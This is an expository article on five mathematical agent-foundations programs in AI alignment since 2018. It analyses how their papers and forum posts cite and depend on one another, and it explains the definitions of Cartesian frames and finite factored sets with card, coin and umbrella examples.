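# How alignment's theories of agency since 2018 cite and build on one another

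## Five research programs on what an agent is

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Most of the work concerns particular trained models. A much smaller body of work concerns the more basic question of what an agent is in mathematical terms. The word covers anything that picks actions in view of their consequences, including people, companies and perhaps bacteria. Since 2018, five small research programs have addressed this question: natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames together with finite factored sets, selection theorems, and boundaries. Each has its own authors, central mathematical object and sequence of results.

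The programs share readers, websites and, in some cases, authors. Their subjects overlap enough that one might expect them to use one another's results freely. We can test this by checking who cites whom and how much the citing work depends on what it cites.

### An agent inside its own world

Someone playing a video game sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pictures. A clever enough player could hold the whole game in mind, imagine the result of each sequence of presses and choose the one that scores best. The player would never have to think about their own brain, even though it is doing the choosing.

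*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) set out the problem for the programs that followed. It contrasts two cartoon characters, Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Emmy is like a player who has put the controller down and must decide how to spend the evening. The world contains the player and is bigger than any model that fits in one head. Friends guess what the player will do and act on the guess. The decision is itself a fact about the world, and the brain that makes it is ordinary matter that can tire, change or work against itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the essay at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They released a lightly rewritten paper version in early 2019 and substantially updated all versions in August 2020.

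Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Each of these properties makes part of the standard mathematics fail. Suppose Emmy can pick up a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. The usual way to compare the options is to calculate what would follow if she took the five, which means dividing by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero, so the result is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a stranger failure, in which a program searches for proofs about its own behaviour, finds a valid proof that "if I take the ten, I get nothing", and therefore takes the five. The proved sentence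 is true only because the program never takes the ten.

Learning also breaks down, because Bayesian reasoning starts from a set of possible worlds and rules out those that observation contradicts, so its guarantees hold only if the true world is in the set. The best-known idealised agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is missing from the first one's set. Learning theorists call this situation, in which the true world is not among the hypotheses, nonrealizable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning from outside the five programs, starts from the same difficulty, that analyses which assume the true environment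 is among the hypotheses no longer apply once the environment may contain agents like the learner.

Demski and Garrabrant surveyed obstacles rather than offering a theory, and they divided the topic into four subproblems: decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, delegating goals to more intelligent successors, and conflict between an agent's parts.

### Four mathematical ideas

Most of the mathematics that follows rests on four elementary ideas. A pack of 52 playing cards is enough for three of them.

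A partition of a set divides it into parts that do not overlap and together make up the whole. Sorting a pack of cards by suit gives a partition into four parts of thirteen cards. Sorting by colour gives a coarser partition, with two parts of 26. Garrabrant describes a partition as a question one can ask about an element of the set in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of AXRP, an interview podcast on alignment research. For the partition by suit, the question is "which suit is this card?"

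The product of two sets is the set of all pairs that take one member from each. A pack of cards is a product of four suits and thirteen ranks, because each of the 4 × 13 = 52 pairs matches exactly one card. The pack is not a product of colour and rank, because two cards match "red seven". Nor is it a product of suit, rank and colour, because no card matches "red seven of spades".

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. The suit of a card drawn at random has an entropy of 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. Learning the card's colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the suit, and seeing the card leaves none. This remaining uncertainty is called conditional entropy. It is zero when what one has learned fully determines what one wanted to know, and small when it nearly does. Conditional entropy is therefore a convenient way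 to turn an exact statement into an approximate one.

Conditional independence needs coins. A bag holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random, without showing it, and flips it twice. Before the first flip, the chance that the second will land heads is 3/4. If the first flip lands heads, the chance rises to 5/6, because the two-headed coin has become the likelier one. But an observer who already knows which coin is in play learns nothing about the second flip from the first. The flips are independent given the coin:

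$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the flips and $\Lambda$ is the coin. The coin is a latent variable, meaning nobody observes it directly but it explains why the observed variables are correlated.

### The programs and their founders

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, sketched the idea of natural abstractions in forum posts and stated it as a hypothesis in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis claims that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. In one of Wentworth's examples, balls bounce around a box without losing energy. Chaos soon wipes out the information about their exact positions and speeds, and the useful facts left are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The hypothesis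 also claims that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of other minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. This matters for alignment because people care about trees and other people, and hardly at all about the particles that compose them. If an AI divided up the world very differently, it would be hard even to specify for it what people want.

Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, though the program's best-developed results are theorems. Its central object is now the natural latent, a latent variable that can be recovered from any one of the observed variables and that makes them independent of one another given its value. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, since distant chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature and any single chunk reveals it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell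 (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of another agent's, if it knows only that both make the same predictions and that the other's latents also explain how the observations depend on one another. The paper replaced one they had written about a year earlier for a conference proceedings, which they called mediocre in the post announcing *Natural Latents*.

The boundary of this program is a matter of judgement. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the program has one to ten full-time researchers and counts Sam Eisenstat among them. Eisenstat's theory, condensation, is about how to divide a description of the world into latent variables so that answering any question requires as little of the description as possible. The entry also lists a paper on factored space models, co-authored by Garrabrant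 and Eisenstat, that descends from Garrabrant's own program.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. Their opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with fleshing out the proof sketches. They ask how an agent can learn and act well in the nonrealizable case, where none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.

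Kosoy and Appel respond by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every second bit is zero. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to the remaining bits, which may be too complicated to predict. Kosoy and Appel instead take the set of all probability distributions that agree on the zeros, whatever they imply about the rest. For a single event, the set gives an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45, where a Bayesian would have one number. The agent prefers the policy that does best under the worst distribution in the set. The program's central object, the infradistribution, adds weights and offsets to such a set so that the agent's choices after learning something stay consistent with the plan it would have made beforehand.

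In an interview on AXRP, Kosoy credits the use of sets of probabilities to the existing field of imprecise probability and says the main novelty is the connection to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. She also counts embedded agency among the problems that run into nonrealizability, since an agent is too complex to fit inside its own hypotheses. A second stage, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), applies the framework to agents that reason about a physical world that includes them. The later publications look more like mainstream learning theory. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* appeared in 2024, followed in 2025 by *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel, and *Ambiguous Online Learning*, by Kosoy alone. The line continued in 2026 with *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform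 Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, which cites both the earlier papers and Kosoy's forum agenda.

Garrabrant's own program has two stages. The first, Cartesian frames, appeared as a series of forum posts in 2020. Standard decision theory takes the line between agent and environment as given, and Garrabrant wanted a mathematics in which one could draw it in different places and compare the results. A Cartesian frame is in effect a table whose rows are the agent's possible actions, whose columns are the environment's possible states, and whose cells hold the resulting worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents a fragment of the theory to philosophers, gives the example of a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway in rain, cloud or sun. Many tables can describe the same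 set of worlds, with the agent as a corporation, its sales department or a single employee. Mathematicians already knew the object as a Chu space, so the contribution is the interpretation of it as an agent and the operations that combine agents or split them up.

Finite factored sets, the second stage, followed in 2021 and deal with time and causation. The usual tool is Judea Pearl's method of drawing variables as dots and causes as arrows, with no loops allowed. Garrabrant argues that this method works badly when one variable is a rough copy of another, and agents produce such copies constantly. A Go player, for example, pictures the outcome of a move and plays the move because of that picture, which brings about the outcome. Treating the picture as an effect of the outcome therefore creates a loop. Garrabrant replaces the arrows with a factored set, which is a set of possible worlds written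 as a product of independent factors, much as a pack of cards is a product of suits and ranks. The factors that determine each variable fix which variables come earlier. He developed the idea further in a 2024 paper on factored space models, written with Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Eisenstat and Holger Dell.

Wentworth began a second program with the post *Selection Theorems* (28 September 2021). Evolution selects organisms, training selects neural networks, and markets select firms. A selection theorem is a result about what structure an agent must have if such a process selected it for doing well in some broad class of environments. Wentworth calls this structure a type signature. It covers which components the agent has (a goal, a model of the world), what passes between them, and how they are embedded in the physical system that implements them. The program is a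 family of theorems, some of them much older than the name, and has no single central object comparable to an infradistribution. Coherence theorems, for instance, imply that an agent that nobody can exploit through a series of bets behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

Wentworth was drawn to the subject because that conclusion fails for financial markets, as he explains in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. An ideal market offers no free money, so it should have a utility function, but it has none. The rate at which it will exchange one company's shares for another's depends on which traders grew rich along the way, and the coherence theorems assume that such history does not matter. Two follow-up posts came within days, one on existing theorems and one on theorems Wentworth hoped somebody would prove. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair,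 2024) takes up a later question of Wentworth's and Garrabrant's, roughly whether something that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A review posted under the name DragonGod calls selection theorems the most promising approach of this kind but doubts that "agent" is the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text is powerful without fitting it well.

Andrew Critch began the newest of the five programs on 26 July 2022. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively, and that exists regardless of what the system thinks. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Critch started from bargaining theory, where the value of a deal depends on what each side would get if the talks broke down. Theorists usually treat that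 fallback as a constant, but one party can threaten or damage the other's fallback during the talks, so it stays constant only if something protects it, as a home protects a person who walks away. In the comments, Jan Kulveit objected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and many biologists had understood the importance of boundaries for years. Critch agreed, and restricted the claim to game theory and related fields. Critch planned for the *«Boundaries» Sequence* to move from these foundations to gaps in approaches to alignment, and then to existential risk. By March 2023 Critch was describing a boundary more abstractly, as an approximate causal separation between regions of a space, and others had adopted the term, including David Dalrymple (davidad).

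### Shared authors and forum posts

Wentworth founded two of the five programs, selection theorems and natural abstractions. When his work on the first draws on the second, that is evidence that he thinks consistently, but much weaker evidence that the result was useful to anybody who did not already share his view. The two programs are still connected. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth hopes to show that selection will shape a system's internal modules to mirror the natural abstractions outside it, a claim that needs both programs to state. The same caution applies to the step from Cartesian frames to factored sets, both of which are Garrabrant's, and in part to links through Eisenstat, who worked on condensation and factored space models. Infra-Bayesianism and boundaries have different founders, but Kosoy's position at MIRI put her close to Garrabrant's work, and Critch's first post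 names embedded agency research as one of the few formal treatments of agents that do not ignore boundaries. None of these people worked in isolation, and ideas could easily have passed between them in conversation without leaving a citation.

A search of academic papers would also miss much of the written exchange. The programs publish mainly on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and their journal-style papers often appear late or cover only part of the work. A footnote in the Cartesian frames paper refers readers to the forum for the full theory. Forum posts use hyperlinks instead of a formal bibliography, and the sites' software adds to each post a list of later posts that link to it. The list under *Selection Theorems* includes Kosoy's 2023 account of her research agenda, a link from one founder's program to another's. The list doesn't show whether a later post's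 argument depends on the linked work or only cites it as a courtesy, so one has to read the post to find out.

Comments are even harder to trace. In a comment on *Selection Theorems*, Linda Linsefors shared a conference paper she had written with James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, on how learning algorithms behave when the environment responds to their probabilities of acting as well as to their actions. Wentworth replied that it was definitely a selection theorem. Five years later, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* listed the same paper in its references, but the entry doesn't show that another program had already counted the paper as its own.

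## What the reference lists show

A citation can mean that a paper could not exist without the cited work, or only that its authors had heard of it. We can tell these apart by asking whether a definition, proof or argument in the citing work would fail if nobody had ever found the cited result. We also have to ignore any restatement of the result in the citing work, because authors often copy a definition to save readers from looking it up, and their paper still depends on the source.

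### The deletion test

A reference is a courtesy citation if the paper's argument would still hold without it. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) counted the ways of writing a set as a product of factors, including the trivial way with a single factor. A set of four elements has 4, a set of six has 61 and a set of eight has 1,681. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not contain this sequence, so Garrabrant added it in April 2021 and listed the encyclopedia among the paper's references, although the mathematics does not depend on it.

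The citation of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) is harder to classify. The paper opens by arguing that a mathematical theory of causality is key to understanding intelligent behaviour, because causal learning is central to human intelligence and because any system that can cope with conditions unlike those it learned in must have a causal model. The second reason comes from a theorem by Richens and Everitt. Without the theorem, the paper would lose that reason, but all its definitions and proofs would stand. The citation therefore seems to be a "courtesy", though a strict reader could call it a small dependence.

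A paper depends on a source if one of its definitions, proofs or arguments would fail without it. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) takes its basic definitions, and a result numbered Theorem 6.8, from Eisenstat's 2025 paper on condensation. The theorem limits how far two good ways of dividing the same data into latent variables can differ. Eisenstat then defines a property, "almost perfect condensation", that makes the limit tight. If two divisions both have the property, and the latent variables in each are different enough from one another, they should match up one to one. This argument starts from Theorem 6.8 and would fail without it. The opening paragraph, which cites the 2025 paper, also cites several forum posts for context, but the argument does not depend on them.

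A translation restates one program's concept in another's terms. In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant describes a Cartesian frame as, in effect, a factored set with two factors, one for the agent's choice and one for the state of the environment. For the driver choosing a road, one factor contains the two roads and the other contains the three kinds of weather, and each of the six combinations leads to some outcome. The translation loses only the information about which factor is the agent. Garrabrant describes this correspondence in a short paragraph without a theorem, and the paper's main results do not depend on it.

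*Factored Space Models* shows how to turn any causal graph of the kind Pearl uses into a factored space. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two groups of variables count as independent given a third in the graph exactly when they do in the factored space.

An extension generalises, strengthens or corrects an earlier result, and the same paper also contains one. In the theory of causal graphs, d-separation is a criterion for reading independence off the arrows. A standard theorem states that variables are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the counterpart for factored spaces, where the variables can include ones computed from others, such as the sum of two. The older theorem follows from theirs, but their proof works with factors and does not use the older one, so the paper extends that theorem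 without depending on it.

The deletion test misses inspiration. Garrabrant's 2021 paper begins with Pearl's method, credits it as the model for the new approach, and then says the rest of the paper will stand alone. By the test, Pearl's book is close to a courtesy citation, but without Pearl, probably nobody would have written the paper. A low count of dependences can therefore coexist with a good deal of influence.

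### Sixty-two references

Four of the programs' formal papers list 62 references between them:

| Paper | References | To its own program | To another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Cartesian Frames* (2021) | 20 | 1 (Garrabrant's 2020 forum series) | 0 |
| Garrabrant, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) | 10 | 1 (the same series) | 0 |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Factored Space Models* (2024) | 27 | 1 (Garrabrant's 2021 paper) | 0, or 1 if Richens and Everitt's theorem counts |
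| Wentworth and Lorell, *Natural Latents* (2025) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 3 | 0 or 1 |

The doubtful case is entry 21 in the reference list of *Factored Space Models*, the theorem about causal models. It has the form of a selection theorem, since it derives part of an agent's structure from the agent's success, but it did not come from Wentworth. The table leaves out *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant cites in 2021, because it posed problems for all the programs and belongs to none of them. The table also leaves out a 2016 paper on logical induction by Garrabrant, Critch and others, which came years before Critch's work on boundaries.

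All three references to program work link works within Garrabrant's own program, and in two of them the later work depends on the earlier. *Cartesian Frames* presents part of the theory from the 2020 forum series and would have no subject without it. *Factored Space Models* restates the definitions it needs and gives a new proof of the main theorem, so a reader can follow it without the 2021 paper. But it still depends on that paper's result, since it calls its models a reframing of the earlier ones and credits Garrabrant with the first proof. The third reference is the translation of frames into two-factor sets.

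The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Both 2021 papers were online by 24 September 2021, four days before Wentworth posted *Selection Theorems* and ten months before Critch's first post on boundaries, so the only other theories they could have cited were natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. *Cartesian Frames* is also written for philosophers, and most of its references are to philosophy and decision theory. The factored sets paper is nearly identical to the forum version, as Garrabrant (2021) explained when announcing the two papers on LessWrong.

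*Factored Space Models* and *Natural Latents* are better evidence because all five programs existed when these papers appeared, but two papers are a tiny sample. Three of the four papers share an author, and the table covers only two of the five programs. It leaves out Eisenstat's condensation paper and the infra-Bayesian papers on learning theory, so it cannot rule out links in those papers.

Wentworth and Lorell cite only five works. They cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for the problem that two models can make the same predictions while having quite different internal structures. They cite three recent works on neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. One finds features inside language models that people can interpret. The other two, including a blog post about merging models, suggest that different networks end up with similar internal representations. These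 four references motivate the question but play no part in any theorem. The fifth, Pearl's *Causality*, is cited for the notation. Removing Pearl's graphs would affect the paper more than removing the other four references, since the proofs consist largely of diagrams, but each diagram abbreviates an equation, and Wentworth and Lorell prove their own rules for combining them.

The list contains none of Wentworth's earlier posts either. It leaves out *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he stated the hypothesis, and the conference paper that this one replaced. Because the list omits even the earlier work in its own program that the paper builds on, the absence of other programs' work is poor evidence that the paper didn't draw on it.

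### Debts to established fields

*Natural Latents* and *Factored Space Models* share only one reference, the 2009 edition of Pearl's *Causality*. (Garrabrant's 2021 paper cites the first edition, from 2000.) Both papers also run into difficulty with how Pearl's graphs handle variables that are exact functions of other variables, such as the average of a list of numbers.

Garrabrant and colleagues want a graph that shows every independence in the data and no others. They show that when some variables are computed from others, there is generally no such graph, so they replace graphs with factored spaces. Wentworth and Lorell ask for less. In their usage a distribution satisfies a graph if it has all the independences the graph implies, and it may have more. They can therefore keep the graphs. To express that $Y$ is a function of $X$, they draw $X$ between two copies of $Y$:

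$$Y \leftarrow X \rightarrow Y$$

This diagram means the two copies of $Y$ are independent once $X$ is known. A variable can be independent of itself only if there is nothing left to learn about it, so $X$ must already determine $Y$. If the diagram holds only approximately, the error is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$.

The two solutions are compatible, but neither paper mentions the other program's solution. Both draw on Pearl, which is enough to explain the resemblance without a link between the programs.

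Infra-Bayesianism also draws heavily on an established field. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, without knowing their payoffs. The background chapter of this master's thesis has three sections on standard bandit problems, one on zero-sum games and one on imprecise probability. Kosoy bases the new algorithm on a well-known one that estimates every arm's payoff optimistically and picks the arm with the highest estimate. The agent then either gets a good payoff or learns that its estimate was too high and can lower it.

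In Kosoy's version of the bandit problem, each arm has a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one. The standard stochastic linear bandit is a special case. The thesis therefore extends the existing theory and also depends on it, whereas *Factored Space Models* extends a theorem about graphs without needing it. Both extend results from established fields rather than from another of the five programs.

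### Contact without citation

The papers also contain signs of contact that don't appear in their reference lists. In the last section of the 2021 paper, which he warns is much more speculative than the rest, Garrabrant asks when a simple description is a good abstraction of something complicated. He suggests that one desirable property is that an agent who knows the simple description would learn nothing more from the details about anything it cares about. Wentworth's hypothesis uses much the same relation, with distant parts of the world in place of the things the agent cares about. Garrabrant cites nobody in the passage, which he calls vague and rough. The two may have reached the idea separately, or one may have heard it from the other.

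The acknowledgements are more informative. In the factored sets paper, Garrabrant thanks eight people, including Critch, Eisenstat, and Alexander Appel, who helped found infra-Bayesianism. The acknowledgements of *Cartesian Frames* also include these three, along with Demski. So Garrabrant discussed this work with people from several of the other programs, or with people who would soon start one. Wentworth and Lorell thank only the two funds that paid for their work.

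According to the contribution statement at the end of *Factored Space Models*, Eisenstat developed "precursor ideas and examples" that grew into the theory, then worked the ideas out further with Garrabrant. Condensation is also Eisenstat's theory, so the statement records one of the most direct personal connections between Garrabrant's program and natural abstractions, which a count of citations would miss.

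### Links between forum posts

Since the reference lists are so sparse, one might hope for more from the forum's lists of incoming links. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains Eisenstat's theory to a wider audience. The site shows 14 incoming links to it, the latest from June 2026. Judging by their titles, they fall into these groups:

| Type of link | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts about condensation itself | 3 |
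| A yearly survey of AI safety research, listed twice | 2 |
| Project updates and retrospectives | 3 |
| Comments | 1 |
| Posts mainly about something else | 5 |

Only the first group plainly engages with the theory at length. A few of the others may use it, including a post on how to tell whether two neural networks are the same, but their titles aren't enough to tell. Readers' votes don't help either, because the survey has by far the highest score of the 14, at 195 points, and surveys mention nearly everything, whether or not they discuss it at length.

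The dates can mislead as well. One link to Demski's post comes from a post dated May 2022, three and a half years earlier. The 2022 post's author must have added the link later, so readers cannot tell from the list in what order ideas passed between posts.

The forum contains explicit comparisons between lines of work, which the formal papers lack. Demski's second sentence likens Eisenstat's goals and methods to Wentworth's. Two of the three posts about condensation make the same comparison. Gillen and Chiang (2026) put it in their title, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, sees a strong "family resemblance" to Wentworth's hypothesis but calls condensation a different formalisation. Under the deletion test, such a resemblance is not a dependence, because without natural latents Demski's account of condensation would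 lose a useful point of comparison but keep all its content.

Counting links can also obscure which work a paper depends on. Eisenstat's 2026 survey of research directions needs Theorem 6.8 from the 2025 paper. The survey also cites Demski's post for context and, alongside the 2025 paper, as a description of condensation's scoring functions, but doesn't need it.

### Factored space models under another heading

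The reference lists give no evidence that Garrabrant's program and Wentworth's have merged or that one now builds on the other, although Shallow Review lists *Factored Space Models* under natural abstractions. None of the 27 references in *Factored Space Models* is to another work under that heading. *Natural Latents* cites one work listed there, a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on neural networks that arrive at similar representations, but that paper comes from outside all five programs and is cited only as motivation.

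There are still good reasons for the grouping. Garrabrant and colleagues want one framework for a system's fine details and its large-scale properties, such as the energies of a gas's particles and the temperature that depends on them. Wentworth and Lorell also use a gas and its temperature, but the example is so common in physics that it is little evidence of contact between them. The survey also refers readers to causal abstraction, which relates causal models at different levels of detail, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that this field shares their broad aim. Eisenstat worked on both factored space models and condensation.

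The survey groups work by the question it addresses, which is sensible for a reader looking for research on abstraction. The survey's list of people working on natural abstractions fits this reading, as it includes Eisenstat but not Garrabrant. Grouping papers by the work they build on would put *Factored Space Models* with Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, since its central definitions come from them.

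## From Cartesian frames to factored space models

Garrabrant's program runs from Cartesian frames in 2020 to factored space models in 2024. Several other people, including a founder of infra-Bayesianism, extended the theory during that period.

### What an agent can control and observe

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, defined a frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. The set $A$ contains the ways the agent can choose to be, $E$ contains the ways the environment can be, and the function gives the world $a \cdot e$ that results from each pair. In one example, the agent takes an umbrella or leaves it at home without knowing the weather:

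| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |

A fact about the world is here the set of worlds in which it holds. The agent controls a fact if one row lies wholly inside the set and another lies wholly outside it, because the agent can then make the fact true or false whatever the environment does. Four worlds give 16 possible sets, and this agent controls only two of them: having an umbrella and not having one. Garrabrant preferred this definition to the usual talk of an agent's outputs because, with control, it hardly matters whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

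This definition of control is strict. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, so both rows lead to the same world in that column. Any set that includes the meteor world now overlaps every row, and any set that excludes it contains no complete row. The agent therefore controls nothing, although it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor comes.

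An agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, some row must give the same world as $a_0$ whenever its result lies in the set, and the same world as $a_1$ whenever its result lies outside. The agent in the table cannot observe rain, because no row amounts to "umbrella if it rains, none if it doesn't". An agent that looks out of the window first has two more rows:

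| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

This agent observes the weather, and it now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant deliberately doesn't say which rows are the basic actions. The first two could be basic and the new ones policies built from them, but one could equally treat "match the weather" and "defy the weather" as the basic options.

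An agent cannot control a fact that it observes, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If the agent controls a fact, then in any column one row $a_1$ lands inside the set and another row $a_0$ lands outside. Observing the fact would require a row that matches $a_0$ when the row itself lands inside the set and $a_1$ when it lands outside. No row can do either in that column, because matching $a_0$ puts it outside and matching $a_1$ puts it inside.

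The extreme cases sound strange. A bystander with only one option observes everything but has no control, while an agent that can choose the world outright controls everything and observes nothing. Garrabrant explains that "observing" something here means being able to condition one's choices on it, and an all-powerful agent could falsify whatever it tried to condition on.

Frames also come with operations for combining agents. Garrabrant (2020) claimed in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that an agent able to choose from the options of either of two others controls exactly what one or the other already controlled. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments. The claim fails, for instance, when one agent can only make a fact true and the other can only make it false, because an agent with both options controls that fact even though neither of the original agents does.

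### Factors in place of agents

Garrabrant told AXRP that he was dissatisfied when he finished the work on frames. A frame starts from a function from $A \times E$ to $W$, and he thought that this function was made of simpler things. A function is a relation in which every input has exactly one output. He wanted a similar account of the product $A \times E$, in which one can change the agent's part and the environment's part separately. The attempt to define "separately" led to the notion of orthogonality.

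Two coin flips are enough to show the new definitions. The set of possible worlds is $\{HH, HT, TH, TT\}$, and it has two factors, the first coin and the second coin. In general, a factored set is a set together with some partitions of it, the factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

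| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First coin | {1} |
| Second coin | {2} |
| Whether the coins match | {1, 2} |

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, so the two coins are orthogonal but the first coin and the match are not. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, so the first coin comes strictly before the match. This fits ordinary usage, because nobody can know whether the coins match before knowing the first coin, whatever order they land in. Garrabrant also proves that $X$ comes before $Y$ exactly when everything orthogonal to $Y$ is orthogonal to $X$, so orthogonality alone determines the order.

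Orthogonality is stricter than statistical independence. If both coins are fair, the chance that they match is one half whatever the first coin shows, so the first coin and the match are statistically independent. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the chance of a match is 51% when the first coin shows heads and 49% when it shows tails, so they are dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example in the 2024 paper but put the bias on the first coin, which would leave the first coin and the match independent. Their point holds if the second coin is biased instead. The two coins are independent of each other whatever their biases, because that independence comes from how the world produces the results and not from particular probabilities.

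Conditioning needs more care. Suppose someone reports that the coins came up equal, which leaves the event $C = \{HH, TT\}$. The first coin alone still determines the first coin, so one might expect its history to remain {1} and the second coin's to remain {2}. The coins would then count as orthogonal given $C$, which is absurd, because each now reveals the other. The definition therefore has a second requirement. A set of factors $J$ can be a history given $C$ only if

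$$C = C_J \times C_{I \setminus J}$$

where $I$ is the set of all factors, $C_J$ contains the combinations of values that the factors in $J$ take somewhere in $C$, and $C_{I \setminus J}$ does the same for the rest. In the example, each coin can still be heads or tails, so the product on the right has four elements and $C$ has two. The set {1} fails, {2} fails for the same reason, and each coin's history given $C$ is {1, 2}. The histories overlap and the coins are no longer orthogonal. Garrabrant's 2021 version puts the same requirement in terms of splicing. Take the first coin from $HH$ and the second from $TT$, and the result is $HT$, which lies outside the event.

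With this definition, Garrabrant proves what he calls the fundamental theorem. Two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

The time order can also rank concepts. For example, a symbol might be either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. It is "grue", a term borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness describe the symbol as completely as number and colour do, but grueness depends on both factors, so number and colour come before it. Garrabrant suggested on AXRP that people may find neural networks confusing partly because individual neurons relate to a network's real concepts as grue relates to blue.

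One cannot always recover this ranking from data. If all four symbols are equally likely, number, colour and grueness are pairwise independent, and any two could serve as factors. The same is true of two fair coins and whether they match. Garrabrant counts this as a major obstacle to applying factored sets to the probabilities a reasoner assigns to logical statements, where he expects such evenly balanced cases to be common.

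### What factored sets kept from frames

The work that followed Cartesian frames kept the definitions of observation and subagent in a new form, introduced a new account of time, and no longer gave the agent a special role.

| Idea | In Cartesian frames | In finite factored sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The rows of a table | Any partition of the set of worlds |
| Observation | Some row carries out each conditional policy | The choice divides into parts that each matter in only one case |
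| Subagent | Its influence on the world passes through the larger agent | It is orthogonal to the world, given the larger agent's choice |
| Time | Mostly a failure, by Garrabrant's own account | One history contained in another |

The umbrella example shows how observation can be expressed with factors. The agent that looks out of the window is modelled with three factors: the weather, a plan for rain and a plan for sun. In the 2021 paper, an agent's choice $A$ observes an event if $A$ is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, $A$ is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The plan for rain observes "rain" because it has no effect on the weather and, on a sunny day, makes no difference to anything. The plan for sun observes "sun" in the same way, and the agent observes the weather because its choice is made up of the two plans.

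The first condition in the definition was originally a lemma, the crucial step in the proof about frames. The lemma was that an observable fact must hold throughout a column or nowhere in it, which means that the agent's choice does not affect it.

The treatment of subagents changed more. A morphism between frames maps one agent's choices to another's, and environments in the opposite direction, without changing any outcome. Garrabrant called one agent a subagent of another if every morphism from the first to the frame in which the agent chooses the world directly passes through the second. One example is a team member whose only contact with the outside is the team's official output. Garrabrant and colleagues' version for philosophers also treats a person who has made a commitment as a subagent of their earlier self, who had more options.

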